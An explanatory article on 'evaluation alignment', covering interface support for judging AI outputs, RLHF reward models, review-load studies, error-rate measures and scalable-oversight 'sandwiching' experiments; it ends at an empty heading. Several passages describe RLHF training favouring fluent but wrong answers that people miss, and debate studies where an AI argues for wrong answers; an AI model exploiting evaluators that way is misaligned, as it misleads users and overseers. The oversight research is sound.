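# Evaluation alignment: interfaces that help people understand, verify and judge AI outputs

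## What evaluation alignment means and how it differs from alignment by training

Evaluation alignment is the aim of helping people verify and understand an AI system's output through the design of the interface, the model, or both. The term comes from human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers. Michael Terry and four colleagues introduced it in 2023 as one of three objectives for systems that people instruct by describing the result they want. The other two concern what the system should make and how it should make it. Elsewhere in AI research, "alignment" usually means training a model to behave as people intend. Evaluation alignment concerns helping a person decide whether an output is good enough to use, which a system can do well even when many of its outputs are wrong.

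### From operating a tool to checking a result

Evaluation alignment is based on an older account of how people use machines. A person gives a computer some input, the computer executes it, and the person looks at the output and decides what to do next. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) described two gaps in this cycle, which designers often call Norman's gulfs. The gulf of execution lies between a person's goal and the commands the machine accepts. The gulf of evaluation lies between the state of the machine and the person's goal. To bridge it, the person has to read the display, interpret it and work out whether the goal has been reached.

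In their example, an operator wants to control how fast the water in a tank rises, but the only meter shows the current level. The operator can work out the rate only by remembering earlier readings and comparing them mentally. A display that graphs the rate of change removes that work without changing the tank, so the improvement comes entirely from how the display presents the information.

A designer can narrow a gulf between user and system by changing the system, and users can narrow it by learning to think in the system's terms. Hutchins and colleagues warn that both approaches have drawbacks. A display that closely fits one question is less useful for others. For example, a graph of how fast a tank's water level is changing is little help to someone who wants to know whether the tank is about to overflow. Practice can make a poor interface feel effortless even though the user still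 does all the translating between their own terms and the system's.

For most of computing history, people crossed these gulfs in small steps, issuing one command, seeing what happened and choosing the next. Nielsen (2023), in *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years*, calls this command-based interaction. Generative AI replaces it with what he calls intent-based outcome specification, in which the user states the result and leaves the steps to the machine. His example is a drawing of a cowboy in a space suit for a magazine cover, which now takes one sentence instead of hundreds of commands in an image editor. He also noted that users who do not know how something was done can find it harder to correct. Nielsen has since described the user's role as moving from operator to supervisor.

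This change moves work towards checking because people who receive a finished drawing or program still have to inspect all of it, without the knowledge they would have gained by making it. Someone who builds it command by command inspects it along the way. In a survey discussed in *Why it is worth making an effort with GenAI* (2025), respondents described spending less effort on gathering information and more on checking at the end whether the AI had got it right. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, reports the same pattern from earlier research on code assistants, with people spending less time on the first draft and more on validating and debugging. Neither source measures how large the shift is.

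The missing knowledge may matter as much as the added work. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an interface withheld AI help until participants had engaged with the task themselves. They later finished an evaluation task faster, without evaluating less well. The proposed reason is that they had already done some of the thinking that evaluation requires. If so, the interface narrowed the gulf from the user's side, though faster work alone does not show that this was the reason.

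### Specification, process and evaluation

Terry and colleagues divided the user's problem into three parts and illustrated them with the example of asking an AI that writes code to "write a TODO app."

Specification alignment means that the user and the AI agree on what to produce. The user states a goal, checks whether the AI has interpreted it correctly, and refines the request until it has. The TODO request leaves out the platform, the features and the visual design, so the AI might ask about them first, or build something and let the user correct it. Specification alignment is separate from how well the AI does the job, so a photorealistic picture that omits an object the user asked for still shows poor specification alignment.

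Process alignment concerns how the AI reaches the result and whether the user can see or control that process. PromptPaint, a research system for generating images, lets a user switch prompts partway through generation. For the TODO app, the user might edit a plain-language outline from which the AI regenerates the code, an example of what Terry and colleagues call a surrogate process.

Evaluation alignment begins once the AI has produced an output. The AI may return dozens or hundreds of lines of code, and the user has to decide whether the code produces the app they wanted. Without changing what the app does, the system could help by adding comments to the code, summarising it in prose, drawing a diagram of its architecture, or running it and showing the result.

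"Alignment" is a slightly odd word for this objective. An early version of the framework called it "evaluation support" and stated that, unlike the other two objectives, it was not about aligning the AI and its actions. The framework included it because an interaction is not complete until the user has judged the output against the goal.

The framework distinguishes two kinds of support for evaluation. Verification support helps people confirm that the output meets their objectives, while comprehension support helps them understand the output, which is much more demanding. A user who runs the TODO app, adds a task, ticks it off and restarts the program has verified a good deal without reading any code. That user still could not say where the app stores its data, or what would break if a second person used it at the same time. This hardly matters for a shopping list, but it matters a lot to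 someone who has to maintain the program. Terry and colleagues considered comprehension worth aiming for when a system matches or exceeds its user's expertise.

Both kinds of support differ from explaining why the system gave the output it did. Interpretability researchers try to find out how a model arrives at its answers internally. Even a perfect account of which parts of a neural network produced line 40 of the TODO app would not show whether that line deletes the right task, but pressing the delete button would. In their established guidelines for human-AI interaction, Saleema Amershi and colleagues ask designers to "make clear why the system did what it did." Terry and colleagues noted that this could mean making models interpretable or providing a rationale, meaning reasons that support the output, and they placed evaluation support closer to the rationale. Explaining how a system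 reached an output can sometimes also help people evaluate it. If an AI reaches a conclusion through a series of reasoning steps, a person who can follow the steps may find the one that fails.

The framework also splits Norman's gulf of execution into one gulf for specifying the goal and another for controlling the process. It replaces his gulf of evaluation with a "Validation Gulf", the difficulty of verifying and understanding an AI's output. This gulf can arise because the output exceeds the user's expertise or comes in a form that does not suit human perception and thinking, as when a competent programmer receives hundreds of lines of code in a few seconds. A better display can help a lot with the form, but it is harder to design an interface that makes up for a lack of expertise.

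Terry and colleagues warned, without proving it, that for sufficiently advanced AI the Validation Gulf may become theoretically impossible to bridge completely for many combinations of user and task. Their warning covers both verification and comprehension, which need not fail at the same point. A school secretary can confirm that a timetable puts no teacher in two rooms at once without knowing how a program found it. People could still verify outputs of this kind long after they had lost the ability to understand them. A long strategic recommendation has no such check, so a person who cannot understand it has little else to go on. Terry and colleagues concluded that the practical aim is to reduce the gulf as far as possible, whether or not anyone can close it.

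### Alignment by training

Alignment by training means changing the model itself so that it behaves as intended. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned models of what people prefer.

RLHF starts with annotators, people whom a developer pays to rate or compare outputs. In the usual arrangement, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out, an annotator reads a request and two candidate answers and chooses the better one. The developer then fits a reward model to many such choices. A reward model is a second model that predicts which outputs people will prefer, and it does so by giving each answer a score, *r*. The standard way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which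 has nothing to do with Michael Terry:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If one answer scores a point higher, its chance rises to about 73%, and with a two-point lead it rises to about 88%. The developer fits the reward model by adjusting it until these predicted chances match annotators' choices as closely as possible. In the last step, the developer tunes the language model to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on the preference data.

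The way annotators see the answers affects how much data they supply. Annotators for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model on which ChatGPT was built, ranked four to nine answers at a time. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, notes that this sped up the collection of comparisons, because a ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, so the developers changed the training procedure to process them together, which reduced overfitting.

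The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. If annotators prefer a wrong answer because it reads well, the reward model learns to score such answers higher, and the language model learns to produce them.

### How each can succeed without the other

Evaluation alignment helps people judge a model's outputs, whereas alignment by training changes the outputs themselves. A well-trained AI might return a flawless TODO app, as 400 lines of uncommented code, to someone who cannot program and has no way to run it. That person cannot tell that the app is exactly what they asked for. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) state more generally, in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, that a model fails evaluation alignment if users cannot verify its correct answers, whatever its score for truthfulness.

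*SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026), a paper about AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf, describes the opposite case. An agent books a flight that lands at 12:30, half an hour after the user's deadline. If the agent reports only that the flight is confirmed, the user will probably assume that everything is in order. If the message gives the price, the route and the missed deadline, and offers a button to find an earlier flight, the user can see the mistake and fix it, even though the agent chose the same unsuitable flight.

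The flight example also shows the limit of evaluation alignment. It makes an error visible, but someone still has to read the message, care about the half hour and press the button for each booking. A better-trained agent would have spared the user this work. But if that agent can still fail, the user needs a way to tell when it has.

### Where the boundary blurs

In practice the two kinds of alignment overlap, partly because writers disagree about whose judgment needs help. Terry and colleagues explicitly restricted their framework to end users, while Shi applies the same term to annotators. He argues that alignment researchers treat the annotator's interface as an implementation detail, although what annotators can see and do there shapes the feedback that training depends on. He proposes a five-stage model of such interfaces, from choosing outputs to collecting feedback.

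Users verify an output against their own goal, whereas annotators judge answers to someone else's request and must either guess the goal or follow the developer's instructions about it. A user who accepts faulty code ends up with a faulty program, but an annotator who prefers faulty code adds a training example that favours it. An interface that helps annotators judge better should give the reward model better data, so for annotators, evaluation alignment becomes a means to training alignment.

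Terry and colleagues also counted changes to the model among the ways to bridge their gulfs. They pointed to three proposals from research on training: having AI systems debate each other in front of a judge, training AI assistants that help people evaluate an output one part at a time, and rewarding a model for sound reasoning steps. Researchers devised these methods to produce better models, but Terry and colleagues expected them also to make outputs easier for ordinary users to evaluate, for instance because users can read the steps.

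Techniques are better classified by what they are meant to improve than by whether they change the model or the interface. A technique serves evaluation alignment if its success is measured by how accurately people judge outputs, even when it involves training. Changing only an annotator's interface can still serve training alignment, if the goal is to improve the model's outputs. Some techniques will have to meet both goals, and meeting one doesn't guarantee meeting the other.

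### How later papers use the term

Long and Chilton keep all three original objectives and add two that happen over time: adaptation, in which the agent adjusts to the user, and recalibration, in which users adjust their trust and expectations to what the agent can do. The initials of the five objectives spell SPEAR. The additions draw on work that treats alignment as a two-way process. For example, Shen and colleagues' *Position* (2024), a review of more than 400 papers, found that research had explored evaluation with humans in the loop much less than automatic evaluation.

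*SPEAR*, a position paper that reports no experiment, also rewords evaluation alignment. Long and Chilton ask how people and agents come to agree on what counts as success. This is wider than asking how a person checks an output, because it includes settling the standard. In their flight example, though, the user has already set the standard, and the problem is the older one of showing whether the booking meets it. Their more useful contribution is the condition that making an agent's actions visible counts as alignment only when it lets users compare the outcome with what they intended and respond to a mismatch. They also describe a user who, after several good bookings, reads only the summary instead of the full itinerary. They treat this as recalibration, but it also directly affects evaluation, because even a good display can't help someone who has stopped reading it.

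Vishwarupe and colleagues scored 16 benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, on whether they measure eight properties of interaction, from 0 (absent) to 2 (explicitly measured). All 16 scored 0 on one of these properties, verification support. Two trained coders scored the benchmarks independently and agreed closely across the whole set (Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement).

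The result depends on a strict definition, as the paper acknowledges. Several benchmarks use AI judges, checklists and written justifications for scores, but these received no credit because they help the benchmark's scorers rather than users. A model's written reasoning did not count either, because no benchmark tested whether it helped anyone check the answer. The annotator interfaces that Shi studies would also seem to fall outside this definition. The two papers, from the same year, therefore use the same term for helping groups of people who hardly overlap.

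In a second study, the team gave three models four different sets of instructions, ranging from a plain chatbot prompt to one that asked for verification support. Coders then rated 180 transcripts without knowing which instructions had produced them. With the verification prompt, Claude Opus 4.7's score for verification support rose from 0.42 to the maximum of 2.00. GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 under all four sets of instructions. Llama 4 Scout responded weakly and did best as a plain chatbot. Designers therefore cannot assume that an aid that works with one model will work with another. The coders rated what the responses contained, such as stated assumptions and signs of uncertainty. No users took part, so the study did not test whether people would catch more errors.

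As of December 2026, searches of preprints find only four later papers that use the term "evaluation alignment" in this sense. Three are by Shi, by Long and Chilton, and by Vishwarupe and colleagues. The fourth, *Urbanite* (2025), presents a working system for analysing city data with AI and takes the three alignments as its design objectives. The problem has received far more attention than the term. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) lists several interfaces that researchers have built to help people find errors, including warnings, displays of the model's reasoning, and a tool that warns users, helps them verify output and lets them audit it. It describes these simply as ways to improve human verification. Studies like these never use the term, but they provide most of the evidence on whether evaluation alignment is achievable.

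## Why people approve wrong outputs and how their judgment is measured

An evaluator, meaning anyone who judges an AI output, may approve a wrong one because they lack the expertise to recognise the error or have too many outputs to judge. Sometimes they cannot see the evidence that would expose the error, or people disagree about what a correct answer would be. Sometimes they could have found the error but did not think it was worth the effort. These causes call for different remedies. A link to the source document helps someone who could not see the evidence, but it does little for someone who cannot understand the document or does not intend to open it.

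### Missing expertise, hidden evidence and disputed answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked people to judge AI answers in fields they did not know, including translation into Lojban, an invented language. One question offered two translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", which differed only in using *klaku* or *krixa*. The AI chose *klaku*, explaining that it means "cry" and that *krixa* means "scream". A reader who knows no Lojban would find the explanation just as convincing if the two meanings were swapped. They could check this answer in a dictionary, but the study also included questions on contract law and surgery, where finding the relevant passage is not enough to judge an answer.

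*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses tasks beyond any single expert's competence by using judgments that only rule an answer out. For instance, a heart specialist may be sure that a patient's problem is not the heart without knowing what it is. Such judgments are still enough to estimate how accurate an AI is. Suppose there are five possible diagnoses, and for each case the specialists rule out one of the four wrong diagnoses at random. A wrong AI answer will match the ruled-out diagnosis a quarter of the time, so if the AI's answers match it in 5% of cases, the AI is wrong in about 20%. This method estimates the AI's overall error rate but can't show whether a particular patient's diagnosis is right.

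In other cases, evaluators have the expertise but lack the evidence. When Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) tested CoSLR, an AI system that helps researchers write literature reviews, in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, users asked for clearer links between the generated text and the papers behind it. Similarly, 119 of the 200 survey respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) described asking for things like a human explanation of the code's purpose, a statement of which parts AI wrote, or a named owner before they review AI-written code.

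Disputed answers are a problem for researchers as well as evaluators. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, had people use a chatbot to answer questions about short stories. Participants found it less helpful on questions of interpretation, such as what a story's message was, than on questions of fact. Readers can reasonably disagree about a story's message, but a study still needs a ground truth, the answers that researchers treat as correct when they score an evaluator's judgment. If five of 100 of these answers are wrong, an evaluator who judges every question correctly scores only 95%.

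### Too much to check

Software companies keep detailed records of who reviewed what, so their data show the effect of volume unusually well. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the product, had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

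The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The share approved without a comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month and handled the extra load by approving more changes without comment. The share of pull requests reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. If the shares and the volumes start from the same baseline, about nine times as many pull requests as before had no human reviewer.

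Whether more faulty code got through is much less clear. The share of changes that reverse an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat these as weak signals because they miss defects and maintenance problems that surface later. A reviewer may also read every line and approve without comment. The study therefore shows that people commented on and reviewed a smaller share of the code, but it does not show how many errors they missed.

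*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at 224 organisations and found a similar decline in review. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on AI-assisted changes and to 46% on changes with no trace of AI. The second drop is consistent with a general shortage of attention. People also reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. He et al. found no such gap when they compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, so part of the gap may come from who uses AI and for what.

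Reviewers themselves report more careful checking. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 125 of the 200 survey respondents described checking AI code more deeply, for example by running it or testing unusual cases, because it can look clean and still be wrong. The two accounts could both be accurate if reviewers check a few changes thoroughly and approve the others with little checking. Respondents also described deciding whether a change deserved their time before putting much effort into it.

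### When a check is worth the effort

Deciding which outputs deserve a check is a cost-benefit judgment. A check pays when

(chance of error) × (chance the check finds it) × (loss if the error gets through) > cost of the check

Suppose a consultant asks an AI for a market figure to put in a client's report. There is a 5% chance that the figure is wrong, looking it up would expose an error 60% of the time, and a wrong figure would cost £600 in rework and lost goodwill. The check is worth 0.05 × 0.6 × £600 = £18. Ten minutes of checking at £30 an hour costs £5, so the consultant should do it. For a pub quiz, where a mistake would cost £10, the same check is worth only 30p, so it makes sense to skip it.

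Better interface design can make a check quicker or more likely to find an error. A link straight to the right table might cut the consultant's check from ten minutes to one. The check would then be worth doing whenever the possible loss exceeded about £17, compared with £167 before.

The rule also shows how reasonable people come to approve wrong outputs. They have to guess the chance of error, and fluent writing can make it seem lower than it is. A consultant who puts that chance at 1% will value the check at £3.60 and skip it. Sometimes the loss falls on someone other than the checker, as when a reviewer spends the ten minutes but a customer suffers if the code fails.

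As AI improves, errors become rarer, and the remaining ones may be harder to find, partly because training on human approval can favour errors that people miss. If a figure has a 1% chance of being wrong and the consultant has a 30% chance of finding the error, a check that costs £5 is worth only £1.80. Across 1,000 such figures, the consultant would spend £5,000 to catch about three of the ten errors, so it would be better to skip the checks and accept the losses.

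This version of the rule leaves out false alarms, where a check leads someone to reject a correct figure. The cost of these errors reduces the check's benefit. If the original check led people to reject 10% of correct figures, and replacing each one cost £50, the check's value would fall from £18 to £13.25, so it would still be worth doing.

### What people say they do

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults, conducted when AI models were considerably weaker than they are now. The survey asked people to describe in their own words whether, why and how they check AI output. Of the 890 people who gave usable answers, 75% described checking at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do. Another 24% said they rarely or never check.

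Respondents' reasons match the terms of the cost rule quite well. Some skip the check because nothing important depends on the output. Others trust the AI, in some cases after checking it at first. Several said that checking defeats the purpose of a tool they use to save time. Those who do check often mentioned clients, responsibility for their work or the fear of looking stupid.

About 25% said they compare the output with other sources, usually through a search engine or another website, and 11% said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. Checking only on suspicion saves effort, but the paper warns that people may not check an output whose mistakes are all hard to spot. Because respondents answered in their own words, the figures for particular methods are probably too low. The overall figure for checking could be too high, because saying that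 you check sounds more responsible.

Respondents also marked phrases they liked or disliked in sample notices. "Verify the results" received about four favourable marks for every unfavourable one, compared with 1.5 for "AI can make mistakes". People seem to prefer advice they can act on, and some asked for quick ways to check results. The survey did not test whether either phrase makes people check.

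CoSLR requires its users to approve the search strategy, choose the papers and validate the final report before the work can proceed. After about 15 minutes with the system, 63 participants, most of them students and researchers in software engineering, rated how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". On a scale from 1 to 5, 22 people chose 4 or 5, another 22 chose the midpoint, and 19 chose 1 or 2. Islam and colleagues conclude that the 22 who chose 4 or 5, about a third of the group, would accept the summaries and reports unchecked.

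That is an inference from a question about trust, because nobody observed whether participants verified anything, and none of them was producing a real review. People who expected to save more time also tended to express more trust (a correlation of 0.30), possibly because they were more enthusiastic about AI in general. High trust was more common among participants who did not identify as researchers (10 of 23) than among those who did (12 of 40), but the groups are too small to establish that the difference is real.

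The study identifies a weakness in the design: a user can satisfy each checkpoint with a single click. Islam and colleagues suggest requiring more of users where an error would do the most harm, for example by making them open a cited source before they accept the final synthesis. This would be a stronger form of cognitive forcing (design that makes people think before they accept an answer), and it follows the logic of the cost rule. They have not tested it.

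### Measuring whether people catch errors

To find out whether people catch errors, researchers give them outputs whose correctness is already known and record what they decide. Five measures matter most:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all judgments that are right, whether the evaluator approves a correct output or rejects a wrong one.
- **The false acceptance rate** is the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator approves.
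- **The false rejection rate** is the share of correct outputs that the evaluator rejects.
- **Time** is how long each judgment takes.
- **Confidence** is how sure the evaluator feels, which researchers can compare with how often the evaluator is right.

Someone who relies on approved outputs wants to know how many of them are still wrong. Let q be the share of outputs that are wrong, f the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate. The evaluator approves a fraction f of the wrong outputs, which make up qf of the total. Correct outputs make up 1 − q of the total, and the evaluator approves a fraction 1 − r of those. Dividing the wrong approvals by all approvals gives

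share of approved outputs that are wrong = qf / (qf + (1 − q)(1 − r))

Imagine 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and two reviewers, Ana and Ben. Ana is strict and Ben approves almost everything.

| | Ana | Ben | No check at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers approved | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Correct answers rejected | 18 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
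| False acceptance rate | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| False rejection rate | 22.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Approved answers that are wrong | 2 of 64 (3%) | 18 of 96 (19%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

Ana and Ben each make 20 mistakes, so they are equally accurate, and approving everything unread would be just as accurate. But Ana catches 18 of the 20 wrong outputs, while Ben catches only 2. If a wrong approval costs £100 and a needless rejection costs £10, Ana's mistakes cost £380 and Ben's cost £1,820. Ben would be the better reviewer only if a needless rejection cost more than a wrong approval.

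The result also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose Ana's habits stay the same but a better AI gets only 2% of answers wrong. About 0.3% of the answers she approves are then wrong, but about 92% of the answers she rejects are correct. A reviewer whose objections nearly always turn out to be wrong may well stop raising them, which would increase her false acceptance rate.

### Sandwiching

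All these measures except time need a ground truth, which is hard to get for the tasks where people most need help. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this as part of research on scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided. The researcher chooses a task on which the AI is better than ordinary people but worse than experts, so its ability is "sandwiched" between theirs. Non-experts use the AI to do the task as reliably as they can without expert help, and experts then judge the non-experts' results.

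The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in if AI surpassed all human experts, except that experts can still grade their work. Cotra, for example, asked whether people with no medical training, and no help from clinicians or the medical literature, could get a language model to give only sound medical advice.

Bowman and colleagues ran the first trial in 2022, in a simplified form. Participants could chat with the AI but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered specialised exam questions from the MMLU test. The other answered questions from QuALITY, a test based on stories of about 5,000 words, and had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Each participant answered 100 questions with an Anthropic chatbot and a different 100 without it.

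| Average accuracy | People alone | Best result for the AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| QuALITY, five-minute limit | 49% | 67% | 77% |

Participants developed some sensible habits. On the exam questions, they asked the AI for individual facts before asking for an answer, or asked it separately whether each option was true or false. On the stories, they asked for quotations and then searched the text for them.

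Participants' confidence rose along with their accuracy, but on MMLU it rose too much, from an average of 54% to 80%. When their combined vote on MMLU reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Participants sometimes accepted plausible false claims because they knew too little to check them. On the stories, however, working with the AI brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy.

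Bowman and colleagues listed several reasons for caution. They recruited five people for each of two tasks but excluded one from each group, because those two scored 84% and 89% without help, well above the AI. Sandwiching requires participants who know less than the AI, but excluding people who know more makes it harder to see when the AI's help is useless. Participants could also discover which strategies worked because they learned the correct answer after each question, which people using AI at work seldom do.

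Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the MMLU conversations and found that participants who went beyond a single exchange with the AI were less likely to be right. They suggest that people may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answer to the rest. The pattern does not prove this, because harder questions might also lead to longer conversations.

That strategy could produce such results without any skill at judging AI. Someone who knows 40% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest would score 55% on average. If an AI gets 60% right, on known and unknown questions alike, using its answers instead of guessing would raise the person's score to 40% + 0.6 × 60% = 76%. That is higher than either would score alone, although the person hasn't checked any of the AI's answers. The advantage over the AI disappears once the AI also knows everything the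 person knows.

To reduce the role of prior knowledge, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban. Each person got four questions, and the AI, GPT-3.5, was wrong on one of them. Participants were right about 55% of the time before talking to the AI and 71% afterward, but they would have scored 75% by accepting every answer the AI gave.

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of false acceptance. Participants faced 192 wrong AI answers. They reached the right answer in 72 of those cases and did not correct the other 62%. Their overall accuracy implies that they also abandoned about 18% of the AI's correct answers. With these numbers, the formula gives an error rate of about 20% among the AI answers they accepted, compared with 25% before anyone checked. This small gain overstates their skill, because in 20 of the 72 successes the AI had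 switched to the right answer during the conversation.

A second experiment gave people internet access and more time. In it, 106 freelancers judged GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, with about 20 minutes to research each one online. Half of them also received an AI-written list of points to look up. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, again close to the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer. As with Ana and Ben, they may have caught some errors but rejected about as many correct answers. The research also made them more confident in the AI's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

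*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to more open-ended work. Non-experts steer a model on software tasks, although they cannot fully specify what they want or reliably check the result. Experts who took no part in producing the output then judge how closely it matches what was intended. This setup is closer to how people use AI than a multiple-choice test is, but the ground truth is expert opinion instead of an answer key.

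### People and AI together compared with either alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest summary of evidence on people working with AI. It covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores.

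On average, people working with AI did much better than people alone (g = +0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone in each experiment, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The paper's closing remark that human–AI systems "often perform worse than humans alone or AI alone" is easy to misread as saying that AI made people worse on average. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies in which AI helps people, so +0.64 may be too high.

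The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both (g = +0.46). When the AI did better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the review shows both patterns with AI of the same accuracy. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. At identifying birds in pictures, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

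This is a problem for evaluation alignment, because people need the most help with checking when the AI knows more than they do. Since 2023, AI has overtaken people on many more tasks. However, the results varied greatly between experiments, and most came from tasks with fixed options. Many of the experiments also measured only overall accuracy, which can hide large differences in how often people accept wrong outputs. A person who lowers average accuracy might still be worth including if they catch the rare error that would do serious harm. Vaccaro and colleagues make this point and recommend measures that weigh errors by how much harm they do.

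The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed all 74 papers behind the review and found that most did not tell participants whether their decisions had been right. There is tentative evidence that results were better in the studies that did, but most of those comparisons are between different studies, so other differences between the studies could explain it.

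Another option is to divide the cases between people and the AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked whether statements were factually accurate. The AI was more accurate than the raters when it was confident and less accurate when it was not, so a system could send people only the cases where the AI is unsure. People would also have fewer cases to check, provided the AI is rarely both confident and wrong.

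### Planted errors, small samples and lay participants

A study needs enough wrong outputs to measure how often people accept them, so researchers often select or plant errors. In some debate experiments, researchers tell an AI to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Someone who accepted everything would score 50% in those experiments but 75% in the ones by Recchia and colleagues, so accuracy figures from the two are not comparable. Suppose evaluators approve 30% of wrong outputs and reject 10% of correct ones. If half of all outputs are wrong, 25% of the approved ones will be wrong, but if only 5% are wrong, 1.7% of the approved ones will be. People who expect frequent errors may also check more carefully than they would at work.

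Errors that researchers plant in a study can be unrepresentative of the ones an AI makes on its own. An AI may argue less convincingly for a wrong answer it was assigned than for a mistake it would make anyway, so the study could overstate how many errors people would catch in ordinary use. Planted errors could also be subtler than natural ones, which would lead the study to understate that number.

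False acceptance rates are calculated only from wrong outputs, so they are very imprecise when a study contains few of them. If an evaluator accepts three of ten wrong outputs, the estimate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If the evaluator accepts 30 of 100, the interval narrows to between 21% and 40%. Both intervals assume that the judgments are independent, but they often aren't, because the same people judge many outputs and many people judge the same ones. In the freelancer experiment, results varied more between questions than between people, and only about 12 of the 48 AI answers were wrong, so recruiting more freelancers would not have told the researchers much about other kinds of error.

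Most of these studies use lay participants, and sandwiching requires them. Lay participants probably miss errors that a specialist would notice, and they have less at stake than someone who must live with the result. Offering them money may not make up for the lower stakes. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, telling half the participants about a possible £6 bonus made no significant difference. However, the bonus depended on how well an AI could imitate their questioning, and nobody earned it.

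Vaccaro and colleagues found that people's ability relative to the AI significantly affected how well the two worked together, but the type of participant did not. Findings from lay participants should therefore apply best to users who are worse than the AI at the task, a group that includes more experts as AI improves.

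## Breaking an output into claims that can be judged one at a time

A long answer is hard to judge partly because the reader has to remember and weigh many statements at once. Decomposition means breaking the answer into small parts, judging each one, and combining the results into a verdict on the whole. This can make each check quicker and errors harder to overlook, but it doesn't give the reader expertise they lack. For example, isolating the claim that *klaku* means "cry" doesn't help a reader who knows no Lojban judge it.

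### The decomposition principle

The method comes from research on how people estimate unknown quantities. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students for figures such as the number of Americans who dropped out of high school in 1969. About half the students answered directly. The rest estimated the US population, the percentage in school, the percentage of students who were in high school, and the percentage of high-school students who dropped out. Multiplying the four answers gave the estimate. Someone who guessed 200 million, 30%, 25% and 10% would arrive at 1.5 million, which is too low by a factor of 1.8, since the true figure was 2.69 million.

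Decomposition did significantly better than direct estimation in nine of 13 comparisons and worse in only one. It helped most with the quantities students knew least about. Of the students who estimated US tobacco production directly, 64% were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of those who estimated the parts.

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) found that splitting a question into parts improved people's estimates for five of six very large quantities but worsened them for three of four smaller ones. In their experiment with 280 people, splitting cut the average error for the annual number of US car accidents from a factor of 93 to a factor of 1.9, but raised it from a factor of 4.9 to 47 for the number of Argentines who immigrate to the US each year. Splitting works best when people have little idea of the total, the parts are easier to estimate,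 and the errors are not all in the same direction. Errors in the same direction compound, so multiplying two parts that are each 20% too high gives a product that is 44% too high.

In these experiments, multiplication combined the parts exactly. But no formula turns verdicts on 15 statements into a verdict on an AI-written essay, so either the evaluator must combine them mentally or someone must choose a rule for combining them.

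### Helpers that each assess one aspect

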